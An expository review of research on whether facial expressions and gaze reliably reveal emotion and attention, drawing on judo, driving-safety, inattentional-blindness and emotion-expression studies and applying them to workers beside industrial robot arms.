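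The second study used commercial videos of 119 instant wins by fighters from 29 countries. Twenty-five winners showed a Duchenne smile within five seconds, and 23 of them were interacting with the audience. The odds of a Duchenne smile were about six times as high when winners were interacting with the audience. The odds were also 2.6 times as high after medal matches as after preliminary rounds, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

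Matsumoto and Willingham (2006), in *The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat*, had used photographs from the Athens Olympics to reach the opposite conclusion. In those photographs, 29 of 40 winners of medal matches showed Duchenne smiles, compared with 24 of 78 in the two later studies combined. Crivelli and colleagues attribute the difference to the photographs, which a sports photographer had taken without a systematic plan. This is plausible, because a photographer looks for striking faces, and video of every win is a better record.

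The judo studies are convincing evidence that very happy people often don't smile, but weaker evidence about what caused the smiles that did occur. A fighter may turn and wave to the crowd because he is delighted, in which case happiness causes both the wave and the smile. A medal is also a crude measure of happiness when everyone in the sample has just won. Only 20 fighters rated their feelings, and those who had shown Duchenne smiles averaged 6.3 out of 7 for happiness, compared with 5.3 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people it could easily be real.

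People also make faces when they are alone, which looks like a serious problem for the theory. Crivelli and Fridlund reply that people who are physically alone still have an audience in mind, such as an absent friend, a god, or a vending machine that kept their change. Experiments support part of this reply, since solitary people's faces changed when they believed that someone elsewhere was watching the same film. But if every solitary face can count as addressed to somebody, solitary faces cannot refute the theory. Basic emotion theory can likewise use display rules to explain away faces that don't fit it. To test either theory, researchers have to specify the audience before they film the face.

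In *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024) analysed video calls, 52 with a researcher's accomplice, and the unscripted conversations of a further 1,315 participants. How much people moved their faces differed greatly from person to person but little between contexts or conversation partners. Everyone on the calls had a human audience, so the result doesn't contradict the judo studies, but it does suggest that the setting influences which movements people make more than how many.

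### One movement at a time

In Scherer's appraisal theory, an emotion comes from a series of checks a person makes on an event, such as whether it is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps or hinders their goals and whether they can cope with it. Each result may change the face. If a robot arm swings across the bench and stops over the box a worker is trying to close, her brows may rise because the movement was sudden, then come down because the arm is in her way. On this theory, the textbook "fear face" combines several such movements, and it should be rare because the results that produce it seldom all occur together.

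On this view, a person can lower their brows (AU 4) because they have met an obstacle or are making a mental effort, without being angry. A worker struggling with a stiff screw may lower her brows for a reason unrelated to the robot.

In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, Namba, Kabir and colleagues (2017) looked for links between single facial movements and feelings. Students at Hiroshima University watched film clips alone and learned only afterwards that a hidden camera had recorded them. They rated 16 emotions after each clip, and coders scored the most expressive moment in each of 116 recordings.

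Three movements were reliably linked to the ratings. Each extra point of reported surprise on a nine-point scale was associated with 3.4 times the odds of raising the inner brows (AU 1). Raising the upper lip was linked to disgust. Tightening the eyelids was linked to both happiness and contempt, so one movement can accompany very different feelings.

Namba and colleagues suggest that the inner brow responds to novelty. Their data are compatible with this but do not test it, because the students rated emotions, not how new or obstructive anything seemed. The inner brow rose in only 12 of the recordings. The brows lowered (AU 4) in 17, but none of the 16 ratings reliably predicted this movement. An appraisal theorist can say that AU 4 tracks effort or obstruction, which the questionnaire did not measure, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

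Constructionists doubt that single facial movements have a stable meaning. Le Mau and colleagues argue that a facial expression is not a sum of elementary parts, because internal and external circumstances interact to shape the whole. Crivelli and Fridlund object to explaining expressions by either appraisals or emotions, because both place the cause inside the person making the expression.

### When the only onlooker is a robot

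The theories lead to different expectations for a worker alone with a robot. According to basic emotion theory, she has less reason to hide fear, because display rules mainly apply around other people, so her face should be at least as informative as it is in company. According to the behavioural ecology view, what her face shows depends on whether she treats the robot as someone to address, and if she sees it as just a machine, she may be frightened and show little. Crivelli and Fridlund expect faces made at inanimate objects to be briefer and less varied than those made at people, but they list robots among the open questions.

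Appraisal theory gives no reason to expect the movements to disappear when no one else is in the workshop, since an arm over the box is still an obstacle. Constructionists would treat the robot as part of the situation, so they would expect a designer to film workers with that particular robot before assuming anything about their faces.

*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) draws on the largest relevant collection of recordings. It covers 578 moments at which something went wrong with a robot, such as a robot bartender that kept asking for an order it had already heard. When people could see an experimenter, they smiled an average of 0.56 times per incident and laughed 0.22 times. When they could not, they smiled 0.41 times and laughed 0.01 times. People in groups smiled nearly twice as often as people on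 their own. Giuliani and colleagues conclude that people do not regard a robot as a partner that can read such signals.

That fits the behavioural ecology view, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an audience, because the tasks differed too. In the assembly task the experimenter always sat out of sight behind a poster wall, while at the robot bar an experimenter was always visible. People also raised their eyebrows more often when no experimenter was in view, which is the reverse of what a simple audience effect would produce. The smiles were poor evidence of pleasure, since they were more common when the robot had a technical failure, and Giuliani and colleagues suspect that they indicated frustration.

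Other experiments suggest that people do treat some robots as onlookers. When a small humanoid looked at people rather than away, the muscle that raises their lip corners became more active, as it did when a person looked at them. Jari Hietanen, the project's director, says in Tampere University's *Study predicts smooth interaction between humans and robots* that people instinctively treat the robot "as if it could see us". *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* reports that people also tend to copy an android's expressions. An industrial arm has no eyes or facial expressions, so these results may not apply to it.

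Even with a human onlooker, the effect of being watched can be subtle. In *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity*, Hietanen, Kylliäinen and Peltola (2019) had 44 people face a live model who either smiled or looked neutral. In one condition, they convinced participants that the model could not see them. Participants' smile-muscle activity differed more between the two faces when they thought the model could see them, but their response to the smile itself was the same in both conditions.

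Crivelli and Fridlund describe a more encouraging project, in which people taught a robot the names of objects. Software used their faces, head movements and gaze to detect whether the robot had just succeeded or failed, and did as well as the average human observer. People evidently did react visibly to this robot. The developers checked the software against what the robot had done, so they didn't have to decide what anyone felt.

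None of these experiments put people through the same event alone, with a robot, and with another person. Without that comparison, a designer cannot tell how much of a worker's facial expression would disappear when her colleagues leave and only the robot remains.

### The reply from basic emotion theory

Basic emotion theorists attribute the variation to factors that affect the expression but not the emotion, including display rules, cultural "accents", differences in facial muscles and measurement error. Similarly, a word remains the same word when people pronounce it differently. Keltner and Cordaro now defend a looser link between expression and emotion, which also means that a facial expression can provide some evidence of an emotion without being a reliable sign of it, as with the actors' scowls.

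This reply works against the claim that variation alone proves faces carry no emotional information, but it is a weaker defence of the textbook patterns. If undisturbed emotion produces those patterns, we might expect stronger emotion to make them clearer. Le Mau and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 444 most intense scenes, and the faces matched the proposed expressions no better than before. However, the intense scenes also tended to evoke several emotions at once, which may have made the result less clear.

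Crivelli and Fridlund criticise basic emotion theorists for using culture to explain only the cases that don't fit their theory. The theorists attribute similar expressions in different societies to evolution, and different expressions to learned rules. But similar customs could also produce similar expressions, and genetic differences could produce different ones. Crivelli and Fridlund point out that about 90 per cent of people are right-handed, yet nobody explains left-handers as right-handers following a local rule.

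The dispute is now mainly about whether the varied facial movements people make during an emotion centre on an evolved pattern. Researchers could help settle it by filming workers during the same sudden movement of a robot arm, sometimes alone with it and sometimes beside a colleague. They would need a sign of fear other than facial expression, such as jumping back, and would have to establish beforehand whether each worker regards the arm as an audience. If workers who jump back look just as frightened alone with an arm they regard as a mere tool as they do beside a colleague, the behavioural ecology view would be hard to defend. If their faces stay blank unless a colleague is watching, basic emotion theorists could not explain this by display rules, which are supposed to make people hide fear from others.

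## The view that gaze shows attention, and the evidence against it

A robot's designer can rely on gaze more than on facial expression. People see fine detail only in the middle two degrees or so of their visual field, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. People from any culture therefore have to point their eyes at a gripper to check exactly where it is, although cultures differ over how long it is polite to look at a face. A camera can measure where the eyes point.

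Inferring attention from that measurement is less certain. A worker looking straight at the arm may not notice that it has started to move, and one bent over a screw may know where the arm is.

### The eye–mind assumption

The best-known statement of the link between gaze and thought comes from research on reading. In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter gave people complete texts of about 150 words and recorded how long their eyes stayed on each word. They related these times to the word's number of syllables, how common it was and other properties. Kliegl and colleagues (1982), who criticised the work, identify two assumptions behind it. The immediacy assumption is that readers finish all the mental work a word requires while still looking at it. The eye–mind assumption is that they work only on the word they are looking at. If both assumptions hold, researchers can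 follow a reader's thinking by tracking their eyes. In *Real Reading Behavior*, Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter tried to build computer models of comprehension on this basis.

Kliegl and colleagues objected that the original analysis mixed up the effort of seeing a word with the effort of understanding it. In their recordings, most of the variation in the time spent on a word came from how many times the eye landed on it, and little from how long each landing lasted. Long words get more landings, so a long gaze does not necessarily mean that the reader is thinking hard.

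A weaker version of the claim has better support. In the three studies behind *What eye movements reveal about later comprehension*, 381 people read long texts and later answered questions about them. A statistical model predicted their scores from overall features of their eye movements, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.38. Eye movements therefore accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores, even though all the relevant information was on the page. In *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements*, Reichle says researchers have made very little effort to find out whether models of the eye–mind link in reading apply to other tasks.

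Better support comes from experiments on the moment before the eyes move. Heiner Deubel and Werner Schneider (1996), in *Saccade Target Selection and Object Recognition*, asked volunteers to prepare to move their eyes to one character in a row. Before their eyes moved, either an E or its mirror image appeared briefly somewhere in the row. Volunteers could tell which it was when it appeared where their eyes were about to land, but did much worse when it appeared elsewhere, even right beside the target. James Hoffman and Baskaran Subramaniam (1995), in *The Role of Visual Attention in Saccadic Eye Movements*, told people to attend to one place while moving their eyes to another. They still detected letters best where their eyes were going.

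An eye movement is thus good evidence that attention has just shifted to its target. If a worker's eyes jump to the gripper, her attention went there first. The experiments don't establish how long attention stays there. A robot that records two seconds of gaze on its gripper therefore has evidence that the worker was attending to it at the start, but has to assume that she kept attending to it.

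### Glances and crashes

Researchers have had their best chance to test gaze as a safety signal in driving, because they can compare where drivers looked with whether they crashed, and identifying a crash doesn't require judging anyone's state of mind. In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers drive cars fitted with cameras and sensors for months, and researchers later examine the recordings of crashes and other incidents.

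The first large naturalistic driving study was the American 100-Car Study. *Assessing the Effects of Driving Inattention on Relative Crash Risk* draws on its recordings of 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, and lists inattention, which includes fatigue, as a contributing factor in 78 per cent of the crashes and 65 per cent of the near-crashes. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) found that when drivers looked away from the road ahead for more than two seconds in total, for any purpose, their risk of a crash or near-crash was at least twice that of normal driving. Short glances to scan the surroundings lowered the risk.

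Researchers express such results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a crash or near-crash when drivers did something with the odds when they didn't, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Klauer and colleagues later compared each crash or near-crash with ordinary driving by the same people in similar conditions, and found a ratio of 1.6 for two or more seconds of looking away within a six-second period. The National Academies, using newer recordings, found a ratio of 2.1 for a nearly identical measure. When the comparison was randomly chosen stretches of driving, Klauer and colleagues' ratio was 2.1 and the National Academies' was 2.0, and few findings about faces have been replicated that closely.

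The newer recordings came from SHRP 2, a much larger American study. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined rear-end events, in which a driver hits or nearly hits the vehicle in front. Looking away in the final second was only weakly associated with crashes, because drivers tend to look back just before or after the impact. Looking away during the two seconds before that final second was strongly associated with crashes.

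| What the driver was doing | Odds ratio for a crash or near-crash | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from 3 seconds to 1 second beforehand | 5.9 | – |
| Texting | 5.6 | 2.2–14.5 |
| Handling a phone or other portable device | 2.7 | 1.4–5.2 |
| Talking or listening on a phone | 0.1 | 0.01–0.7 |

Most of the crashes nevertheless followed glances shorter than two seconds. A long glance is more dangerous than a short one, but long glances are rare, so short ones account for more crashes. Typically, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car in front began to close and looked back too late. The National Academies call this a mismatch between how long the glance lasted and how fast the situation changed during it. A one-second glance that is harmless when the car in front keeps its speed can cause a crash when that car brakes hard, but a camera aimed at the driver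 records the same glance in both cases.

Four of the drivers who crashed, or 9 per cent, had kept their eyes on the road ahead for the full 12 seconds before the impact, compared with 12 per cent of drivers in the matched stretches of ordinary driving. Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and where someone looked ten seconds before a crash hardly affects the risk. Still, if watching the road without a break gave strong protection, the difference would probably be larger.

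Crashes are so rare that, even with a sixfold increase in the odds, nearly every gaze warning would come when no crash was about to happen, the same problem as with the startled face. Drivers may accept these false alarms if the warning is only a beep, but their acceptance also depends on how often they hear it.

### Europe's distraction warning

The European Union has turned this research into a legal requirement. Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 sets the technical rules for advanced driver distraction warning systems, which track the driver's eyes and sound an alarm or vibrate. According to the Norwegian legal database Europalov, the rules have applied to new types of vehicle since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. Other countries may follow, because the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the European one in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs,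 *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2025).

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a car's warning system to determine when the driver's "visual attention is not directed towards the driving tasks". But the system only has to measure how long the driver's gaze stays in a zone that begins 30 degrees below eye level. This zone includes the lap, the gear lever and usually the central screen, but not the windows, a 10-degree margin around them or anything more than 55 degrees to either side. The car must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds of gaze in this zone at 50 km/h or more, or after 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. In difficult conditions the manufacturer may add up to 1.5 seconds. A very brief glance out of the zone and back doesn't reset the timer.

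The system need not warn a driver who turns to talk to a passenger for ten seconds, or one who reads a phone fixed to the windscreen. Manufacturers may extend the zone and try to detect cognitive distraction, meaning that the driver's mind is elsewhere, but they don't have to do either. The regulation thus relies only on the inference that a driver who stares into her lap for several seconds is not watching the road, which is hard to dispute.

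The time limits are longer than those recommended in the research. A European Commission document on distraction thresholds found two recommended limits for a single glance, 1.6 and 2 seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 28 metres in 2 seconds and 49 metres in 3.5. A 3.5-second limit will miss most of the glances that preceded the SHRP 2 crashes, but a warning with a shorter limit would go off far more often during harmless driving. No single limit suits every road. *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (2023), which also uses SHRP 2 data, recommends a longer limit on roads with controlled access, such as motorways, and a shorter one elsewhere. At intersections, the system would ideally tolerate no glances away from the road.

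The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise false warnings but sets no maximum rate, and the quality of the systems varies widely. For What Car?'s *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), testers drove six new models around a ten-mile loop while keeping their eyes on the road as much as possible. Four cars gave no distraction warnings, the MG HS gave two and the Leapmotor C10 gave three. Only one of the five warnings came while the driver was looking at the road ahead. One came when the driver glanced out of the side window before a manoeuvre, another when the driver glanced sideways approaching a junction, and two, one in each car, when the driver read another warning message on the instrument panel.

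In those four cases the camera may have measured the gaze correctly. The driver had looked away from the road ahead, but for reasons to do with driving. The glances to the side were of the kind that lowered the risk in the 100-Car Study, and the European rules don't require a warning for them. The test was small, with one lap per car, but it shows that more precise eye tracking would not remove this type of error, because the system would also need information about why the driver looked away.

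There is less evidence that people switch the warnings off than the complaints suggest. What Car? reports that many drivers do so but gives no figure. The system must let drivers switch it off, and must turn itself back on each time the car starts. The figure in the title of Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) covers safety technology in general. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* covers a German survey in which only 35 per cent of drivers were very satisfied with their assistance systems and false alarms reduced acceptance, but it did not single out gaze warnings either. When the requirement reached all new cars, n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) found testers annoyed by the beeping, and Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026) mentioned reviewers whose cars mistook normal blinking and head movements for drowsiness.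 A count of how many drivers disable the gaze warning, and after how many false alarms, would be more useful to a robot's designer than any of these reports. Euro NCAP, which awards cars their safety ratings, told What Car? that its 2026 test procedures would look at on-road performance and driver acceptance.

### Attention without an eye movement

The oldest objection to reading attention from gaze is that attention can move without the eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. *Orienting of Attention* (1980), by the American psychologist Michael Posner, describes a task that measures it. Volunteers kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and pressed a key as soon as a light appeared to the left or right. Posner checked that their eyes stayed still. In some trials, an arrow first pointed to the side where the light had an 80 per cent chance of appearing. In others, a neutral sign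 gave no hint.

Compared with their responses after a neutral sign, Posner's participants responded faster when the light appeared on the side an arrow had indicated and slower when it appeared on the other side. Their eyes hadn't moved, so their attention must have shifted on its own. Posner compared attention to a spotlight that people can aim independently of their gaze. Two people with identical gaze can therefore be attending to different places.

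The differences amounted to a few tens of milliseconds. If a robot's arm moves at one metre per second, a delay of 40 milliseconds lets it travel another four centimetres, which matters only at very close range. Posner's volunteers eventually saw the light wherever it appeared, since they were waiting for it and the screen held little else. His experiments show that people can attend to a place they aren't looking at, but they don't suggest that someone facing a robot would miss its movement altogether. A person would miss it only if they were busy with something else.

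### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is engaged elsewhere. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count basketball passes in a video. About half failed to notice a person, in some versions wearing a gorilla suit, who walked through the game. In *The Effects of Eye Movements, Age, and Expertise on Inattentional Blindness* (2006), Daniel Memmert tracked the eyes of children who watched the film. Those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about a second on average, as long as those who noticed it, so looking elsewhere does not explain why they missed it.

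Experts can also miss things they look at directly. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, the small round spots that can indicate cancer. The radiologists scrolled through each scan as a stack of images. In the last scan, the team had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over several images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

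If the four radiologists who noticed the gorilla also looked at it, then 16 looked at it and 12 of them (75 per cent) missed it. That figure should not be applied to a robot, because the gorilla was partly transparent, nobody had reason to expect it, and the task required radiologists to ignore anything that didn't look like a nodule. But a worker searching a circuit board for a faulty joint is also filtering out everything else, and she may filter out the robot arm reaching across the board.

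Another objection is that people in these experiments might see the object and forget it before anyone asks. This matters for safety because someone who saw the arm and then forgot it would still have had a chance to duck. David Strayer, Frank Drews and William Johnston recorded where people looked in a driving simulator and later tested their memory for roadside billboards (*Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*, 2003). Drivers who had been talking on a hands-free phone were about half as likely to recognise a billboard they had looked directly at. Forgetting could explain that result, but in *Cell-Phone-Induced Driver Distraction* (2007), Strayer and Drews measured the brain's electrical response as the car in front braked, and one component linked to attention was about half its usual size during a phone conversation. At least part of the loss therefore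 occurs as the event happens.

Accident investigators call the corresponding error on real roads "looked but failed to see". A driver at a junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle, pulls out and hits it. Expectation seems to contribute. For *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles* (2018), Kristen Pammer and colleagues asked 56 people to judge whether photographs of traffic showed a safe situation. The last photograph contained an unexpected vehicle, which 65 per cent of viewers missed when it was a motorcycle and 31 per cent when it was a taxi. The experiment measured what people noticed, so it provides little evidence about where they looked, but it suggests that people more easily overlook what they don't expect. Someone looking towards a robot arm that has stood idle all morning may likewise fail to notice it start moving.

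The simulator results seem to clash with SHRP 2, where talking on the phone was associated with a tenth of the usual odds of a rear-end event and none of the crashes involved a phone conversation. The National Academies offer several explanations. Drivers on the phone may text less and look around the cabin less, so they are more often looking at the road when the car in front brakes. Drivers also seem to react fairly automatically to a vehicle that rapidly grows larger in view, and conversation may not interfere with that reaction. Conversation might still cause a driver to miss a red light, which requires interpretation, but the analysis covered only rear-end events and could not test this.

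If that explanation is right, the kind of movement matters as much as the direction of gaze. An arm that swings straight towards a worker's face grows in her view like the braking car, and may get her attention even if she is thinking about something else. An arm that slides sideways into the space where she is about to put her hand doesn't grow in this way, so she could look at it without noticing it.

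### A wandering mind

People can also lose track of a task without turning to another one. In a dissertation on mindless reading, Schad describes episodes in which "our mind is elsewhere yet the eyes still move across the text". Readers notice only afterwards that they have no idea what they read. This contradicts the eye–mind assumption in reading, the task it was developed to explain.

People's eyes move somewhat differently when their minds wander during reading. In *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (2010), Erik Reichle, Andrew Reineberg and Jonathan Schooler had four people read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility* while a device tracked their eyes. When the readers' minds wandered, their eyes rested longer at each stop, and how long they looked at a word depended less than usual on whether it was rare or common. Software could in principle use these differences to detect mindless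 reading, but it would have to know the text and how long each word normally takes, and nobody has comparable information for looking at a workbench.

Drivers may look straight ahead more when they are distracted. *Mind Wandering Behind the Wheel* (He et al., 2011) found that people in a driving simulator scanned less from side to side when their minds wandered. Mentally demanding conversations also tend to concentrate drivers' gaze on the middle of the road. A monitor that gives higher scores for a steady forward gaze would therefore score these drivers higher when they were thinking less about the traffic.

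Some evidence suggests that mind wandering causes crashes. For *Mind Wandering and Driving*, Cédric Galéra and colleagues (2012) interviewed 955 drivers treated at a hospital in Bordeaux after a crash. Of those responsible for their crash, 17 per cent reported having intense, distracting thoughts just before it, compared with 9 per cent of those not responsible. After adjustment for other factors, drivers who reported such thoughts had about twice the odds of being responsible. But the drivers were relying on memory, and those who had caused a crash may have searched harder for a reason. No camera recorded their eyes, so it is also unclear how many were looking at the road.

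### Looking away without losing track

The opposite error is to treat someone as inattentive because she looks elsewhere. Vision outside the central two degrees is poor at detail but responds well to movement, and drivers use it constantly. Heikki Summala and colleagues tested its limits on real roads. In *Maintaining Lane Position with Peripheral Vision during In-Vehicle Tasks* (1996), experienced drivers could use it for the continuous, familiar task of staying in their lane while they looked at a display inside the car, and did so better than beginners. Peripheral vision was poor for detecting a sudden event. In *Driving Experience and Perception of the Lead Car's Braking When Looking at In-Car Targets* (1998), drivers who looked down at a display were slow to notice that the gap to the car ahead was closing, and experience did not help them.

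How far to the side a person looks also matters. The National Academies suggest that glances at mirrors and side windows are safer than glances at a phone partly because they keep the road closer to the centre of view, so the driver may detect an approaching vehicle sooner. Similarly, a worker looking at a screw 15 degrees from the gripper is better placed to notice the gripper than one who has turned to a shelf, although neither is looking at the robot.

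Workers also have other ways to tell what a robot arm is doing. Many arms make a sound when they move, which a worker can hear with her back turned unless the workshop is loud or she wears ear protection. An arm that repeats the same cycle every 20 seconds also becomes predictable, so an experienced worker knows when to lean back without looking. But if the robot departs from its routine, she may be worse off than a nervous beginner who keeps checking it.

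In *Minimum Required Attention* (2017), the traffic researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström propose that drivers are inattentive only if they take in too little information to meet the demands of the situation. A driver on an empty, straight road may have attention to spare for the radio. But a driver who looks straight ahead at a busy junction is inattentive if she never checks the cycle path on her right, whether or not she is also doing something else and whether or not she crashes. Kircher and Ahlström left the outcome out of their definition because investigators who know that a crash happened can always find something the driver should have looked at.

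The idea explains the results from the road better than a fixed time limit does, because it accounts for the safe scanning glances, the short glances that ended in crashes, and the advice to set different timers for motorways and junctions. It also allows for drivers taking in information through peripheral vision or hearing. But it is hard to apply, because somebody has to specify what each situation demands, and no one has a complete list for a junction with pedestrians, parked vans and a low sun. Without an independent specification, calling a driver's attention "too little" could become another judgement made with hindsight.

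An earlier algorithm by the same researchers, AttenD, uses a simple rule that can detect repeated short glances away from the road. It gives the driver a two-second buffer and warns when the buffer is empty. The buffer drains in real time while the driver looks away from the road and refills at the same rate, after a delay of 0.1 seconds, when she looks back. If she looks at a mirror or the speedometer, draining starts only after one second. If a driver looks at a screen for 1.2 seconds, at the road for 0.5 seconds and then at the screen again, the first glance leaves 0.8 seconds in the buffer and the look at the road restores 0.4. The warning therefore comes 1.2 seconds into the second glance, when neither glance is close to the 3.5-second limit in the European rules.

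SHRP 2 gives moderate support to this kind of accumulation. The National Academies tested a measure in which drivers' uncertainty about the road grows while they look away and fades while they look back. Adding this measure and a measure of glance length to the record of the critical two seconds improved the prediction of crashes and near-crashes, but simply adding the share of time spent looking away in earlier periods did not. Most of the predictive power still came from where drivers looked at the critical moment.

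### Two inferences of unequal strength

There is much stronger evidence that a worker will miss a robot arm's silent, unexpected movement when she is looking away than that she will notice it when she is looking towards it.

A person who is looking away from a robot's arm probably doesn't know what it is doing. She can't see the arm if it is outside her field of view, and she sees it poorly if it is at the edge. If the arm is silent she can't hear it, and if it moves unexpectedly she can't predict where it will go. Her memory of where it was also becomes outdated the longer she looks away. A half-second glance away is weak evidence that she has lost track of the arm, since she will look back before much has changed. After several seconds, it is reasonable to assume that she doesn't know what the arm has just done. This assumption will often be wrong if the arm is noisy or its cycle is familiar,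 but the error only makes the robot more careful than it needs to be.

The second probability depends on what she is thinking about. It may be close to zero for someone waiting for the arm to hand her a part, but it was around three in four for the radiologists. The camera records the same gaze in both cases, so the robot can't determine which figure applies. Looking towards the arm improves her chances of noticing it, since people rarely see something in detail if they never look at it, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

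A robot that slows when a worker has looked away for some time therefore relies on the better-supported inference. One that speeds up because she is looking at its gripper, as the Italian arm did, relies on the weaker one, and if that inference is wrong, the arm moves faster beside someone who hasn't noticed it. Errors in gaze estimation and obstacles such as sunglasses make both inferences less certain.

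### From the driver's seat to the workshop floor

Even the better-supported inference depends partly on the layout of a car. A driver sits in a fixed seat, with her eyes within a few centimetres of a known point. The European rules define every zone by angles from that point, and the manufacturer can place the camera to suit it. A person walking around a robot turns, bends and steps behind things, and the camera may capture only the back of her head much of the time.

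In a car, the scene that matters most is also always in front of the driver, so "eyes off the road" has a stable meaning. The dangerous part of a robot moves, sometimes behind the worker's back, and it may not be the gripper. An elbow joint can trap a hand while the gripper is still and in full view. In a warehouse, the worker may also need to watch a forklift, so looking away from the robot could be the safest thing to do.

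Working beside a robot arm also differs from driving as a task. Drivers have to watch the road, so a long look at the lap is nearly always a lapse. A worker beside an arm usually has to look at something else to do her own job. By the standard of minimum required attention, she may need to give the robot very little, especially if its designers have arranged for it to keep its distance. The robot also controls its own movement and can stop when she looks away, whereas a car goes unsteered when its driver does.

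The time limits carry over worst. A delay of three and a half seconds is tolerable in a car because the road ahead is usually clear for longer than that. A robot arm moving at one metre per second crosses a one-metre bench in one second, so a warning timed to the European limit would come well after the collision. If the designer shortens the limit to half a second, almost every look at the screw will count as distraction, and the robot will spend the shift moving very slowly. The National Academies conclude that a glance away from the road is perfectly safe only if the driver has left enough margin for a sudden change during it. Beside a robot, that margin depends on the arm's distance and speed, which the controller can measure without tracking anyone's eyes.

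## How often a felt emotion appears on the face

To find out how often an emotion appears on the face, researchers have to induce it in people, confirm by some other means that they feel it, and count how many make the predicted expression. Ekman's early theory predicts that most people will make the expression unless they are hiding what they feel. The behavioural ecology view predicts that the count will depend on who is watching, and constructionists expect it to be low.

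Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. When they counted only complete expressions scored with FACS, the average rate was .13, so a robot watching someone who feels one of these emotions would have about a 13% chance of seeing the full predicted expression. The average rose to .23 when they also counted partial expressions, such as raised brows without a dropped jaw, and accepted other scoring systems. A robot that detected partial expressions too would still miss the emotion about 77% of the time. On Barrett and colleagues' reliability scale, .23 is weak evidence and .13 falls below that level.

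The third average, a correlation of .30, relates how strongly people said they felt an emotion to how strongly they showed the predicted face. Squaring it gives 9 per cent of shared variation. Suppose a robot used the strength of a worker's expression to estimate how afraid she was. Its typical error would shrink to √(1 − 0.30²), or 0.95, of what it would be if the robot ignored her face and always guessed the average. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the chance that the more expressive of two randomly chosen workers is also the one who feels more is

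1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 0.60

A coin toss would be right half the time.

These figures are averages across six emotions and many situations. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and it varied between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

### A large effect and a weak sign

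Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied that the same numbers strongly support a reliable link between emotions and the predicted facial signals. They put the effect at up to 1.5 times the average in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects that social and personality psychologists have reported.

The two sides mean different things by "reliably". Witkower and colleagues mean that the association is real and that researchers can expect to find it again. If the true correlation is .30, a study of 85 people has about a four in five chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Durán and Fernández-Dols mean that a person who feels the emotion will usually make the face, which is plainly false for these six emotions taken together. Each side is right by its own definition, but only the second definition is useful for a robot that has to judge one worker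 at one moment.

The result also weakens basic emotion theory less than it first seems to, because a correlation of .30 is within the range that Keltner and Cordaro had already conceded. It counts against the older idea that an emotion produces its facial expression unless something stops it. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) cite both sides of the dispute. They accept that people are more likely to smile when happy than when not, but call the general link between feeling and face "weak and variable".

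Witkower and colleagues also object that the meta-analyses excluded certain studies, including those that follow the same person through several events and studies of amusement, which Durán and Fernández-Dols kept out of their main analyses of happiness. This objection has some force, because comparisons between people confuse what they feel with how expressive their faces are in general. A mildly amused person with an expressive face may show more expression than a delighted person with a still one. Following one person through several events removes that problem.

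An earlier review, *Coherence between emotion and facial expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013), shows how much the exclusions could matter. It treats the within-person correlation between emotion and expression as the most informative measure and reviews the laboratory evidence one emotion at a time.

| Emotion | People who showed at least part of the predicted face | Average correlation within a person |
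|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% for single jokes, 90% for an unexpected funny event | .56 to .73 |
| Surprise | 4% to 53%, mostly below 40% | .46 |
| Disgust | 11% to 37% | .04 to .35 |
| Sadness | – | .24 and .74 |
| Anger | 4% | .19 |
| Fear | 6% to 33% | .06 and .11 |

The disgust row omits one study with higher rates, whose coders had also counted lowered brows as disgust.

Adding amusement and the within-person studies would therefore raise the overall average, as Witkower and colleagues say. It would do little to raise the averages for fear and anger, the emotions a robot most needs to detect. The highest rate for fear comes from people with a severe dread of spiders who had to approach one, and even in that group two thirds showed no part of the fear face. Still, the evidence on both emotions is thin. The 4 per cent for anger comes from schoolchildren whose opponent cheated them out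 of a prize. The within-person correlations for fear and anger come from a single study in which people only imagined upsetting scenes.

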